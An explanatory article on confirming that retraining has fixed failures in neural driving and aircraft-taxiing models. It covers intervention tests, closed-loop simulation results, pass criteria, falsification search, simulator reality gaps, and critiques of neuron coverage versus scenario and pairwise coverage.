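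Retraining on images from inside the limits raised accuracy on real photographs by 4.50 to 18.65 percentage points. Retraining on HUDD's selection or on random images lowered accuracy for two of the three networks. The researchers ran each retraining three times and kept the run that did best on the test set, so all these figures are somewhat inflated.

Lionel Briand, who worked on all three systems, later co-wrote *Search-based DNN Testing and Retraining with GAN-enhanced Simulations* (2024), which adds a network that makes simulated images look realistic before engineers use them for testing or retraining. A single fault can make many inputs fail, so a developer who reports 500 repaired failures may have repaired only one fault. *CAFD* (2026) uses clusters to estimate how many separate faults a network has.

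### When the suspected mechanism is wrong

Engineers can often confirm a suspected mechanism in ordinary code by reading the program, but in a neural network it remains a hypothesis. *Txt2Sce* (2025) gives an example from ordinary code, comparing scenarios that differed in the car's starting position. Autoware failed to set off when the car started in the opposite lane, and the researchers traced this to a mismatch between two planned paths that sent the program into an infinite loop.

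If the hypothesis is too narrow, a poor repair can look complete. Suppose the engineers decide that the car fails to detect people behind vans. They collect van footage for retraining and build van scenarios for testing. The retrained car passes every scenario, including the held-out ones, but those also contain vans, so the team doesn't discover that the car still fails to detect people behind hedges.

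Adding variants doesn't solve this if they all come from the same hypothesis. DiBenigno writes that a developer whose software handles the original failure and thousands of variations has "Deterministic Confidence" that the specific vulnerability is gone. His post gives no test results. Thousands of changes to the weather and the pedestrian's clothes would still leave out the hedge.

A family of tests can also be too broad. If it includes cyclists whose path the car predicts badly, the retrained model will fail some of the tests for reasons unrelated to hidden pedestrians, and the team may discard a good repair.

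Sometimes a failure has a cause that nobody would have anticipated. In HUDD's head-pose experiments, the faces in two clusters of images had visible white teeth. None of the training images showed teeth, and Fahmy and colleagues suspect that the teeth confused the network.

Engineers can, however, test a hypothesis by intervention: they change the suspected cause, leave everything else alone and see whether the failure goes away. In the van example, suppose they have three candidates. The perception network may miss half-hidden people, it may miss dark coats at dusk, or the planner may wait too long after a person first comes into view. Each predicts different results for the old model:

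| Change to the scene | Misses half-hidden people | Misses dark coats at dusk | Planner waits too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same scene at noon | fails | passes | fails |
| No van, so she is in full view from the start | passes | fails | passes |
| Planner receives her true position as soon as any part of her is visible | passes | passes | fails |

If the old model passes all three tests, the failure may occur only when a person is both wearing a dark coat at dusk and half hidden. The last test requires a separate planner, so it cannot be run on an end-to-end model.

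Retraining can also test whether a cluster of errors has its own cause. *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives* (2026) reports experiments in which a network was retrained on 85% of the examples in one cluster of its errors. This fixed the fault that the cluster represented but not the faults of the other clusters, as expected if each cluster had its own cause. The clusters came from the best of several clustering methods, and the datasets included film reviews and handwritten digits, so the result may not hold for driving.

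A driving team could try the same by retraining on its van scenarios and testing on the hedge scenarios. If performance improves much more on the hedge scenarios than on unrelated failures, the van and hedge failures probably belong to one family. If it doesn't improve on the hedge scenarios, either the mechanisms differ or the network has learned something specific to vans. In both cases, the team has no grounds to claim that the hedge failures are fixed.

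A search for the boundary can only vary what the simulator can produce. In the SEDE experiments, the researchers left out five of the 31 clusters because they could not generate suitable images for them. They suspect that the network failed in one of these five because of jewellery, which the simulator could not draw.

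## Checking the retrained model in scenarios

Once engineers have a family of van scenarios, they can test the retrained model on it. They specify the situation, sample values for its parameters, simulate the drive, score it and report the result.

Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, built a test that closely resembles the van incident. A pedestrian walks out from behind a parked vehicle into the car's path. The researchers set the difficulty by choosing the time to collision (TTC) when she first becomes visible, then calculating when she has to start walking. TTC is the number of seconds the car would need to reach her at its current speed. They sampled 50 test scenarios from each of four TTC ranges between 1.1 and 2 seconds, so easy cases could not outnumber hard ones.

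In the closed-loop tests, the pedestrian starts walking when the car reaches a set position rather than at a fixed time. If she started at a fixed time, a retrained car that approached more slowly could arrive after she had crossed and pass the test without having to react.

During the run, the simulator renders what the cameras would see, and the model plans a path. The simulator then moves the car along the first half second of that path and renders the next images. Afterwards, engineers check the recorded positions and speeds against the pass criterion.

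Engineers also have to confirm that the intended situation occurred. *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems with the VIVAS framework*, by Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta, automates this for highway scenarios in CARLA with a monitor that checks every run against both the rule and the planned scenario. If a scripting error leaves the pedestrian standing behind the van and the car drives by without touching anyone, the run should not count as a pass in the intended situation, because the car never had to yield. If the car hits the van before she moves, it has failed in an unplanned situation, which engineers have to investigate separately. A report should therefore count passes and failures separately for runs where the intended situation occurred and runs where it didn't. It should also name the weights and the simulator version so that others can repeat the runs.

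### Replay, simulation and the test track

Log replay, the check that takes the least effort, is an open-loop test on the real images of the original recording. It is informative only until the retrained car would have driven differently from the recorded one. In the van incident, 1.5 seconds after the pedestrian appears, the recorded car is 1.3 metres from her and still travelling at 40 km/h, and the images show her from that position. A retrained car that braked firmly after half a second would be almost 5 metres from her at that point and would have slowed to 15 km/h.

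In closed-loop re-simulation, engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator such as CARLA, which draws it like a video game. The simulator can show the view from wherever the car goes, and engineers can move any object, but the images look artificial.

Neural reconstruction starts from real recordings. Luo and colleagues used 3D Gaussian splatting, which fits many small, semi-transparent coloured blobs to the recorded images so that a computer can draw the street from positions where the camera never was. They reconstructed 140 scenes from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, and added 3D models of parked vehicles and pedestrians. The generated images are most reliable close to the original route.

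On a test track, the vehicle, cameras and brakes are real. Luo and colleagues used a Ford E-Transit van in an empty car park, using a rope to pull a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board out from behind a parked vehicle. They tested each version of the model in only five drives towards the dummy.

The researchers tested several versions of two vision-language-action models, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive. In open-loop retraining, the model learned to reproduce the paths of an expert, which was a hand-written driving program. In closed-loop retraining, the model drove in the simulator, and the expert supplied the right path from wherever the car ended up. A passage counted as safe in the simulator if the car got past the crossing point without hitting anything or leaving its route, and on the track if the safety driver did not have to brake.

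| Version | Open loop: plans without a collision | Closed loop: drives that hit the pedestrian | Closed loop: safe passages | Track: safe passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, original | 26.1% | 35.6% | 59.5% | – |
| AutoVLA, open-loop retraining | 57.9% | 74.9% | 22.7% | – |
| AutoVLA, closed-loop retraining | – | 12.3% | 78.5% | – |
| ReCogDrive, original | 39.0% | 43.6% | 15.3% | 1 of 5 |
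| ReCogDrive, open-loop retraining | 76.5% | 9.8% | 42.9% | 4 of 5 |
| ReCogDrive, closed-loop retraining | 53.4% | 4.9% | 85.9% | 2 of 5 |

Open-loop retraining more than doubled AutoVLA's open-loop score, but in closed loop the retrained model hit the pedestrian about twice as often as the original. A developer with only the open-loop result would have concluded that retraining had fixed the failure. This can happen when a model keeps putting off braking. A plan to start braking in half a second may avoid the pedestrian and pass the open-loop test. But in closed loop the car carries out only the first half second of each plan, so a model that plans like this every time never brakes.

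The closed-loop simulator didn't reliably predict performance on the track either. In the simulator, the closed-loop version of ReCogDrive had twice as many safe passages as the open-loop version, but on the track it had half as many. With five drives each, that could easily be chance. However, the closed-loop version also did worse when the researchers had both versions plan from camera images of the expert's drives on the track. Only 64.5% of its plans were free of collisions, compared with 98.9% for the open-loop version. The researchers suspect that closed-loop training neglected the later part of each plan because the simulator never used it. The timing also differed, as the network took about 0.8 seconds to produce a plan on the van, while the simulator let it replan every half second.

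### Deciding whether a run passed

The simplest pass criterion is that the car hits nobody. If C(t) is the area the car covers at time t and P(t) the area the pedestrian covers, the car passes if

C(t) ∩ P(t) = ∅ for every t.

Luo and colleagues treat the car as a 4.7 by 1.9 metre rectangle and the pedestrian as a circle with a 30-centimetre radius. In their open-loop test, they check every tenth of a second whether the two shapes overlap.

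A criterion based on time to collision also demands a margin. While the pedestrian is in the car's path,

TTC(t) = g(t) / v(t) ≥ τ

where g(t) is the distance from the front bumper to the pedestrian, v(t) is the car's speed and τ is the shortest time the team accepts.

A signed robustness score measures by how much the car kept or broke a rule. For the rule that the car must keep one metre from the pedestrian, the score is

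ρ = min (d(t) − 1 m), taken over all t at which the car moves faster than walking pace,

where d(t) is the distance between the car and the pedestrian. A positive score means that the car kept the rule. The original near miss scores −0.4 metres, and swerving past her at a distance of 1.2 metres scores +0.2. If retraining only moves the score from −0.4 to −0.1, the car still fails, but engineers can see that it has improved.

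The same run can meet one of these criteria and fail another. Suppose the retrained car approaches the van at 40 km/h, detects the pedestrian 18 metres ahead and brakes at 7 m/s² after half a second. Another version of the car has already slowed to 25 km/h beside the van and then brakes in the same way. Walking pace is 5 km/h, and the team requires a time to collision of at least 1.5 seconds.

| Criterion | Approach at 40 km/h | Approach at 25 km/h |
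|---|---|---|
| No collision | pass (stops 3.6 m short) | pass (stops 11.1 m short) |
| One-metre rule | pass (ρ = +2.8 m) | pass (ρ = +10.2 m) |
| TTC of at least 1.5 s | fail (falls to 1.0 s) | pass (falls to 2.1 s) |

The faster car passed the collision criterion but failed the stricter time-to-collision (TTC) criterion, and both verdicts are defensible. It stopped in time, but on a wet road that allowed braking at only 5 m/s², it would have stopped just 10 centimetres from the person in its path. A team that uses only the collision criterion accepts a car that reacts well, while a team that uses the TTC criterion also requires the car to slow down before anyone appears.

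It helps to score these two behaviours separately. After open-loop retraining, ReCogDrive slowed down before the parked vehicle in 63.1% of the plans Luo and colleagues checked for this, up from 29.7%. To measure its reaction to the pedestrian, they compared its plan at the moment she appeared with its plan for the same scene without her. Her presence shortened the planned path by more than a metre in only 18.5% of cases, up from 4.5%. So the model had mainly learned to slow down near parked vehicles, and its collision score did not show this.

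None of the three criteria penalises a car that stands still. A third model in the study, LAW, hit no pedestrians in closed loop before retraining, but it covered only 4% of the expert's distance and never got past the crossing point. Retraining can also cause this problem. When the researchers left scenes without a pedestrian out of ReCogDrive's training data, the share of its plans without a collision rose from 75.1% to 94.4%, but its progress in scenes with nobody to yield to fell from 66.9% to 22.4%. A pass criterion therefore needs a minimum for progress as well as limits on danger.

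Combining all the measurements into one score can still hide how well a model makes decisions. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) compares CARLA's overall driving score with decision accuracy, which measures how well a model chooses between stopping and driving on. BridgeDrive had the fourth-highest driving score but the lowest decision accuracy of all the driving models, 0.26. TF++ had the lowest driving score, even though it stopped at every blocked gap in one group of tests.

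### Searching for failures that remain

A retrained model can pass a fixed list of scenarios and still fail in scenarios that lie between them. Falsification is a directed search for parameter values that make the model break a rule. If X is the set of allowed values and ρ(x) is the robustness score of a run with values x, engineers look for an x in X with ρ(x) < 0, usually by minimizing ρ. They use the score to choose where to search next. A run that kept the one-metre rule with 20 centimetres to spare is a better place to continue from than one with 5 metres to spare, but a plain pass or fail result would not distinguish them.

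Scenic is a programming language for describing scenarios with ranges and probabilities. In the van example, engineers might write that the pedestrian appears 10 to 40 metres ahead and that the car's speed is between 20 and 50 km/h, with every value equally likely. VerifAI is a toolkit that draws concrete scenarios from such a program, runs them in a simulator, scores them and uses the scores to choose the next ones. One of its methods, cross-entropy sampling, starts with broad probability distributions, runs a batch of scenarios, makes the values with the lowest scores more likely, and repeats.

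A search that finds no failures after retraining doesn't prove that none are left, since it may have missed a small region of scenarios. If the search does find failures, the share of failed runs isn't an estimate of how often the car would fail on the road, because the search deliberately looks for failures.

### A complete cycle, on an aircraft

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used Scenic and VerifAI to find failures in TaxiNet, diagnose them, retrain the network and check it again. TaxiNet is an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft as it taxis along a runway. The network uses images from a camera on the right wing to estimate how far the aircraft is from the centreline and at what angle it is pointing, and a hand-written controller does the steering.

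In each simulated run of 30 seconds, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 metres of the centreline in the first ten seconds and stay there. If e(t) is its distance from the centreline in metres, the robustness score is

ρ = max over s from 0 to 10 of [ min over t from s to 30 of (1.5 − e(t)) ].

The inner minimum is the worst moment after time s, and the outer maximum gives the aircraft the benefit of the best s.

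The researchers wrote a Scenic program that started the aircraft up to 8 metres from the centreline, up to 30 degrees off course and anywhere along 2,000 metres of runway, in daylight and varying weather. They sampled more than 4,000 runs at random. TaxiNet met the requirement in 55% of them and left the runway in 9.1%.

To find the causes, the researchers plotted the scores against each parameter. TaxiNet did badly in the early morning, when the light was dim. It also veered off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where another runway crosses and interrupts the markings. Its results on clear afternoons were erratic, and they suspected the aircraft's own shadow, which moves across the camera image as the day goes on. When they turned off shadows in the simulator and changed nothing else, the erratic results disappeared.

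Next, they gave the controller the aircraft's true position and heading instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft then met the requirement in every run that had failed before, so the network had caused all the failures. The equivalent test for the van is to give the planner the pedestrian's true position.

The researchers then trained new networks, with the same amount of data and the same training settings as the original.

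| Training images | Met the requirement | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original set | 55% | 9.1% |
| New set, sampled at random from the Scenic program | 82% | 3.9% |
| New set, spread evenly over the program's ranges | 83% | 0.6% |
| New set, with more images from the crossing and the start of the runway | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the improvement came from new images of varied conditions, which also removed the dependence on the time of day. Adding images of known trouble spots improved the results by only a few more percentage points. With those images, the aircraft rarely left the runway at the crossing, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline, which counts as a failure under the 1.5-metre rule. The network trained on them had the best overall score of the four, but it did worse than the other two new networks on the rest of the runway.

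Fremont and colleagues also ran cross-entropy sampling on the network with 82%. After about 1,200 runs, the sampler had placed 79% of its probability between 1,400 and 1,600 metres along the runway. So the search had used only the scores to find the crossing, the main weakness left after the first retraining.

The researchers tested the new networks in the same flight simulator and with the same Scenic program that had supplied the training images for two of them, so the percentages apply only to those conditions in that simulator. Even the best network failed in about one run in seven.

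### How far to trust a simulated pass

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways a simulator can mislead developers. It can hide failures by being easier than reality, which gives developers false confidence, or it can produce failures that would not happen on the road, which wastes their time on false alarms. False confidence is the greater danger when the test is meant to show that a failure has been fixed.

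Faulty images can cause either problem. Luo and colleagues discarded simulated training scenes in which the pedestrian was less than 25 pixels tall when she appeared, or in which a standard detector did not recognise her as a person. This removes badly rendered people, but filtering test scenes the same way might also remove the half-hidden pedestrians who are hard to recognise in reality, and those are the ones that matter after the van incident.

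Simulated traffic is often unrealistic too. The pedestrian in Luo and colleagues' scenes walks in a straight line at constant speed, whereas a real one may stop or jump back. Simulated drivers who follow recorded tracks do not react either. If the retrained car brakes earlier than the old one did, a recorded car behind may hit it, and engineers then have to judge whether a real driver would have stopped. They can use simulated drivers who react, but the result then depends on how realistic those reactions are.

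Researchers have worked more on narrowing the gaps between simulation and real driving than on measuring them. In 76% of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, researchers tried to reduce the gap, but only 61 studies reported more than one kind of measurement, such as how similar the sensor data were and how similarly the car behaved. Even with more realistic images, a car that passes a test in the simulator may still fail it on the road.

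Simulated tests can also be flaky, meaning that identical runs give different results. *Beyond Infraction Scores* reports that fixing the random seed for the traffic does not prevent this in CARLA. In *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026), results varied across 30 repetitions of an identical simulation, even without simulated sensor noise. One reason was that the parts of the simulation ran as separate programs, whose timing depended on how long each computation took. The other was that the car's controller calculated its movements with a method that did not always return the same answer. For a small mobile robot, *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) names the physics engine, rounding and communication delays as further causes.

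Lambertenghi and colleagues treat this variation between runs as separate from the gap between simulation and reality. A simulator could produce the same wrong result every time. Making it fully repeatable can also hide failures, because engineers then test only one of the many possible timings. If the retrained car stops in time only when its camera images arrive promptly, a simulator that always delivers them promptly will not reveal the problem.

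To reduce the computing time spent on repeated runs, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) investigated in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* whether machine learning could identify flaky tests from fewer runs. A team could then use most of its repeated runs on those tests.

Engineers usually reduce the gap between the simulator and the real car by calibration, which corrects only the differences they think to measure. They measure how quickly the real car brakes and how long its computer takes to plan, then set the simulator to match. Luo and colleagues, for example, could make the simulator wait 0.8 seconds for each plan.

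Another response is to use several simulators. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* runs each test in more than one simulator and directs the search towards failures that occur across simulators. This suits a team that wants to find failures without false alarms. A team confirming a repair should instead count a scenario as passed only if the car passes in every simulator. A failure that appears in just one simulator may be an artefact, but that simulator may also be the one that renders dusk correctly. Using several simulators does not protect against a flaw they all share, such as missing camera glare.

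Physical tests check the model outside the simulators, and engineers can combine them with simulation. In a vehicle-in-the-loop test, a real vehicle drives in partly or wholly virtual surroundings, so a virtual pedestrian can step out in front of it without danger to anyone. Lambertenghi and colleagues (2025) compared such tests with pure simulation, mixed reality and fully real driving in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a small-scale vehicle on indoor courses. They caution that results from a small vehicle may not apply to a full-size car.

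Track tests with a full-size car are too few to establish how often it fails. Even ReCogDrive's improvement from one safe passage in five to four in five could be chance (Fisher's exact test gives p ≈ 0.2). Track tests are more useful for checking the simulator. Engineers can pick a few scenarios near the boundary between passing and failing, and run the old and new weights in each, both on the track and in simulation. If the simulated car stops for the dummy where the real one does not, the team cannot rely on simulated passes in similar scenarios until it knows why the results differ.

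## Measuring what the tests have covered

A retrained driving model can pass every test even if the tests include only a few of the situations it will meet on the road. Measuring coverage helps a team see how much the tests leave out. Structural coverage counts parts of the network itself, such as the neurons that respond to at least one test. Scenario coverage counts the tested conditions in the operational design domain, such as an oncoming school bus at dusk. Because retraining changes the network's weights, only scenario coverage means the same thing before and after retraining.

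### Counting neurons

Programmers have long measured code coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during testing. For a neural network this is almost useless, because much the same lines of code process every image. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a small unit that combines outputs from the previous layer into a single number, and it counts as covered if that number exceeds a threshold in at least one test:

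NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : out(n, x) > t for some x ∈ T}| / |N|

N is the set of neurons, T is the set of tests, t is the threshold, and out(n, x) is the output of neuron n for test x, scaled to between 0 and 1 within its layer. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates how coverage depends on the threshold with a network of six neurons. Four neurons exceed a threshold of 0, which gives 67% coverage, but only one exceeds 0.75, which gives 17%.

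The threshold makes an even bigger difference in real networks. Across the eight networks in the study, small sets of unaltered images covered an average of 86% of the neurons at a threshold of 0, 23% at 0.2 and 1% at 0.75.

Researchers have since proposed many refinements. Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, compare several and provide a tool that computes them:

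- k-multisection neuron coverage divides each neuron's usual output range into k sections and counts how many of them the tests reach.
- Neuron boundary coverage counts outputs beyond either end of that range, and strong neuron activation coverage counts only those above the upper end.
- Top-k neuron coverage counts the neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test.
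- MC/DC, adapted from conventional software, originally requires tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

The networks they measured include TaxiNet, the network that keeps an aircraft on the runway centreline.

All these figures depend on the network as well as the tests. In *DeepXplore*, the same 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered 57.7% of the neurons in one network, 76.4% in another and 83.6% in a third. The old and new versions of a single driving model would probably differ less. In Harel-Canada and colleagues' study, two steering networks with the same number of layers and neurons had initial coverage of 13.3% and 14.7% at a threshold of 0.2.

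Even if neuron coverage stays the same after retraining, the tests might no longer cover the same behaviour, because a neuron that used to respond to flashing red lights may now respond to wet asphalt. The refinements that use a neuron's usual range take that range from the training data, and retraining usually adds to the data, so the range can change too. So if a team adds twenty tests, retrains the model and sees neuron coverage rise from 60% to 65%, it can't tell how much of the rise comes from the tests.

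A situation such as "an oncoming school bus with flashing red lights at dusk" describes the street, so its meaning doesn't change when the model is retrained. A team can run the old and new models in that situation and compare them directly.

### Whether neuron coverage finds faults

Neuron coverage could still be useful for testing one fixed network if tests that cover more neurons also found more faults. Some early studies suggested that they do. Those studies generated their tests by searching for adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make the network err. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that this search, rather than higher coverage, probably explains why the tests found faults.

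Harel-Canada and colleagues examined the question more directly. They altered sets of 100 images with two standard attack algorithms, to which they had added a term that rewards neuron coverage. They used eight networks, including two that predict a steering angle from a camera image, and produced 2,095 test sets containing over 200,000 images in total. For each of the 64 combinations of network, attack and threshold, they correlated coverage with the share of altered images that the network got wrong.

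Only 2 of the 64 correlations were strongly positive (0.7 or higher), and 33 were negative. Both strong correlations came from the same digit-reading network under the same attack. Under the other attack, that network's correlations at the same thresholds were −0.16 and −0.10. For the steering networks, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30. A driving team could not have used neuron coverage to predict which test set would find more errors.

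Increasing coverage also made the tests worse in other ways. In one experiment, Harel-Canada and colleagues started with equal numbers of each handwritten digit and altered the images until coverage had risen by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of them as an 8, a digit that tends to activate many neurons. When the researchers ran the published tools DeepXplore and DeepTest on driving scenes, many of the resulting images were completely white but were still labeled with the original steering angle.

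One limit of these results is that the "faults" are wrong outputs on deliberately altered images, not instances of dangerous driving. Another is that the method itself may have produced some of the negative correlations, because the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35% as the researchers gave the coverage term more weight. The researchers warn against making neuron coverage the goal when generating tests, though they don't call it useless.

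Other studies have not supported the use of coverage to guide testing either. *Correlations between Deep Neural Network Model Coverage Criteria and Model Quality* (Yan, Tao and colleagues, 2020) compared tests generated to raise coverage with tests from gradient-based attacks, which calculate how to change an image to increase the network's error. The coverage-driven tests were less effective at uncovering defects, and retraining on them did less to make the network robust. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replicated the study, added a larger network and a dataset of higher-resolution images, and came to the same conclusion.

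A newer measure called Neural Coverage (NLC) needs no threshold and measures how much the neurons' outputs vary across the tests, separately and together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) argue in *Revisiting “Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing”* that NLC isn't really a coverage measure. They say coverage should not fall when a team adds tests, should not depend on the order of the tests, and should have a known maximum so the team knows when to stop.

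When coverage is measured by variance, adding tests can lower it. For a single neuron, two tests that produce outputs of +10 and −10 have a variance of 100, and adding tests with outputs of +5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. NLC avoids this by ignoring any test that doesn't raise the value, but then the result depends on the order of the tests. The same four tests give 100 if the large outputs come first and 62.5 if the small ones do. On real image networks, shuffling the test images changed the result by up to 10.42%.

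Kim and colleagues also made 101 deliberately faulty versions of an image classifier. The ordinary test images exposed 44 of them. The images exposed 46 after the researchers altered them slightly to bring them closer to the point where the network would change its answer. The difference is small, but NLC's inventors had assumed that images altered in this way make a weaker test set. Kim and colleagues suggest that regressions may appear on such borderline inputs after further training. For the van, those inputs would be scenarios that it barely passes or barely fails.

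A more basic reason to doubt neuron coverage is that it can be complete while combinations of features remain untested. Harel-Canada and colleagues imagine a driving network in which one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs. A single image containing both activates both neurons, so coverage is complete even if no test shows a stop sign on an empty road. Many driving failures depend on such combinations, which scenario coverage can count.

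### A school bus in ten tests

To measure scenario coverage, engineers first list the conditions they think matter. For a car that has to stop for school buses, the list might look like this:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Direction of the bus | oncoming, same way as the car, side-on |
| Signal | flashing red, flashing amber, off |
| Light | day, dusk, night |
| Road layout | two lanes, four lanes, junction |
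| Child visible | yes, no |
| Other cars passing the bus | yes, no |

In this example, the car must stop whenever the bus's red lights flash, on any of these roads and whichever way the bus faces. When they are not flashing, the car may drive on with care.

The list gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 324 combinations. Goyal and colleagues report that a run in CARLA took five to ten minutes on average, depending on the driving model. At that speed, running each combination once would take a single machine 27 to 54 hours, and the team would have to repeat all the runs for every new set of weights.

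Combinatorial coverage requires fewer tests than trying every possible combination of conditions. Its most common form, pairwise coverage, requires every pair of values for two different conditions to occur together in at least one test, for example an oncoming bus at night. If a failure always occurs when two particular values meet, a test set with pairwise coverage will trigger it.

There are 106 pairs of values to cover. The four dimensions with three values form six pairings with 9 pairs each, which makes 54. Combining each of them with each of the two yes/no dimensions adds 48, and combining the two yes/no dimensions with each other adds 4.

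Direction and signal alone have nine pairs, so no set can have fewer than nine tests. Nine would be enough for the four dimensions with three values, but not for all six. In a set of nine, each value of those four dimensions appears in exactly three tests. "Child visible" must have the same answer in at least five of the nine, and any five include three that share a value in one of the four dimensions. If they share "night", for example, those are all the night tests, and night never occurs with the other answer. The minimum is therefore ten, and this set achieves it:

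| Test | Direction | Signal | Light | Road layout | Child visible | Other cars passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | oncoming | red | day | two lanes | yes | yes |
| 2 | oncoming | amber | dusk | junction | yes | no |
| 3 | oncoming | off | night | four lanes | no | no |
| 4 | same way | red | dusk | four lanes | yes | no |
| 5 | same way | amber | night | two lanes | yes | yes |
| 6 | same way | off | day | junction | no | yes |
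| 7 | side-on | red | night | junction | no | no |
| 8 | side-on | amber | day | four lanes | no | yes |
| 9 | side-on | off | dusk | two lanes | no | yes |
| 10 | side-on | off | day | two lanes | yes | no |

The night tests are a quick check. Tests 3, 5 and 7 together cover every direction, signal and road layout, and both answers to each yes/no question.

The ten tests cover 100% of the pairs but only 3% of the 324 full combinations. They cover 192 of the 372 possible combinations of three values, so there is a good chance they will miss a failure that needs three conditions at once.

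Suppose the retrained car stops correctly for buses that face the same way as it does or stand side-on, but stops for an oncoming bus with flashing red lights only if a child is visible. It passes all ten tests. Test 1 is the only one with an oncoming bus and red lights, and it includes a visible child. In test 3, the bus is oncoming and no child is visible, but the lights are off, so the car correctly drives on. In test 7, the lights are red and no child is visible, but the bus is side-on, so the car stops. The car would still fail in the 18 of 324 combinations that have an oncoming bus, flashing red lights and no visible child, which differ only in light, road layout and passing cars.

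Covering every combination of three values would expose this failure, but it takes at least 27 tests and would still miss some failures that need four conditions. Paracosm, a simulation tool that Goyal and colleagues describe, lets engineers choose how many values each combination includes. For continuous values such as speed, it uses dispersion, which measures how large a gap the tests have left.

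### Coverage-driven verification

In coverage-driven verification, engineers decide in advance which situations the tests should cover. Software generates and runs scenarios meant to produce those situations, then measures which of them occurred. The engineers use the gaps to plan the next round of tests.

Goyal and colleagues applied the VIVAS framework to highway driving. The tested car stays in the middle of three lanes while two other cars move around it. They divided the tested car's surroundings into eight areas, such as ahead in the left lane. A scenario specifies the area each of the two other cars occupies first and the area it occupies later. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 × 8 = 4,096 scenarios, of which they chose 144, partly by removing mirror images.

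VIVAS finds a way to produce each scenario with a model checker, a program that looks for a sequence of events that breaks a stated rule. If A is the first arrangement of the cars and B the second, the rule is

¬F(A ∧ X(F B))

where F means "at some time from now on" and X means "at the next step". In words, the cars never reach A and then B. When the model checker finds a sequence that breaks this rule, that sequence becomes the scenario. VIVAS then converts it into instructions for the simulated cars. With four kinds of weather and three starting positions, the 144 scenarios made 1,728 runs for each of four learned driving models.

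| Model | Scenarios that occurred at least once (of 144) | Runs in which the planned scenario occurred (of 1,728) | Runs with a crash into a car ahead | Runs that did not reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interfuser | 90 | 816 | 253 | 229 |
| TCP | 64 | 235 | 19 | 1,020 |
| TF++ | 86 | 610 | 228 | 230 |
| LAV | 35 | 231 | 222 | 743 |

The 144 scenarios were the same for every model, but how many of them occurred depended on how the model drove. TCP stopped whenever another vehicle approached in the next lane, so the planned sequence often didn't happen. A retrained model may drive at a different speed or brake earlier, so tests that used to produce a dangerous situation may no longer do so. The team therefore has to measure coverage again after retraining, even if the tests haven't changed.

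The coverage results also help to interpret the crash counts. TCP had by far the best crash record of the four models, with 19 crashes in 1,728 runs, but the planned scenario occurred in only 235 of those runs. If a retrained model started to drive like TCP, a developer who looked only at the crash counts could mistake the drop for a repair.

A problem with the test setup may also keep a scenario from occurring. Goyal and colleagues found that the tested car's speed varied by up to 1 m/s, so the other cars sometimes missed their planned positions relative to it. The simplified traffic model also assumed gentler acceleration and braking than the vehicles in CARLA showed. Engineers need to establish whether a missing scenario is impossible, whether the simulator failed to produce it, or whether nobody tried it.

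Foretellix sells software for this process to developers of automated vehicles. Its demonstration *Coverage Driven Verification using Foretify & Metamoto’s Simulation as a Service platform* uses Autoware as the system under test. Engineers write a verification plan and an abstract scenario, and the software generates thousands of concrete scenarios and finds places on the map where they could happen. After the simulations, engineers use the results to decide what to test next and when to stop.

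Foretellix's *AI-Driven Analysis of AV Driving Data* describes workspaces that combine road data with simulation and contain millions of test runs. In its example, an engineer sees a verification grade of 65.45% and asks an AI assistant where the biggest gaps are. The gaps it lists include night-time lane changes in dense traffic. Whether a run passes depends on fixed rules, not on the assistant. Both pages are marketing, and neither compares how many failures this method finds with how many the same number of random scenarios would find.

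### Using coverage to check a repair

Suppose the team discovers the failure with the oncoming school bus on the road and retrains the model. The part of the failure family that can be described using the list consists of the 18 combinations with an oncoming bus, red lights and no visible child. If the team reports 200 passed tests, measuring coverage can show that all of them took place in daylight on two-lane roads, and so included at most two of the 18 combinations.

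Measuring coverage of the wider domain shows where the tests could have missed regressions. The signal is off in 108 of the 324 combinations. If the tests skip these, nobody knows whether the retrained car now stops for every bus, including those it should drive past.

Either gap can go unnoticed when a team reports only a percentage. A team could test the other 306 combinations, report 94% coverage, and never test the failure it was trying to repair. A list of the untested combinations is more useful than the percentage, especially if it shows those in the failure family separately.

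Tests can achieve high coverage even if the car fails them. Interfuser had the highest coverage in the VIVAS experiment and also the most crashes. In 32 of the 90 scenarios that occurred, the car crashed into a vehicle ahead in at least one run. Engineers therefore need to record the result for each combination as well as whether it was covered.

Full coverage also doesn't show that the team chose the right dimensions. The school-bus list doesn't include when the lights turn red. A car might stop for a bus that is already flashing red but drive on if the signal changes from amber when the car is 20 metres away. It could still pass all 324 combinations if the lights were red from the start of every test.

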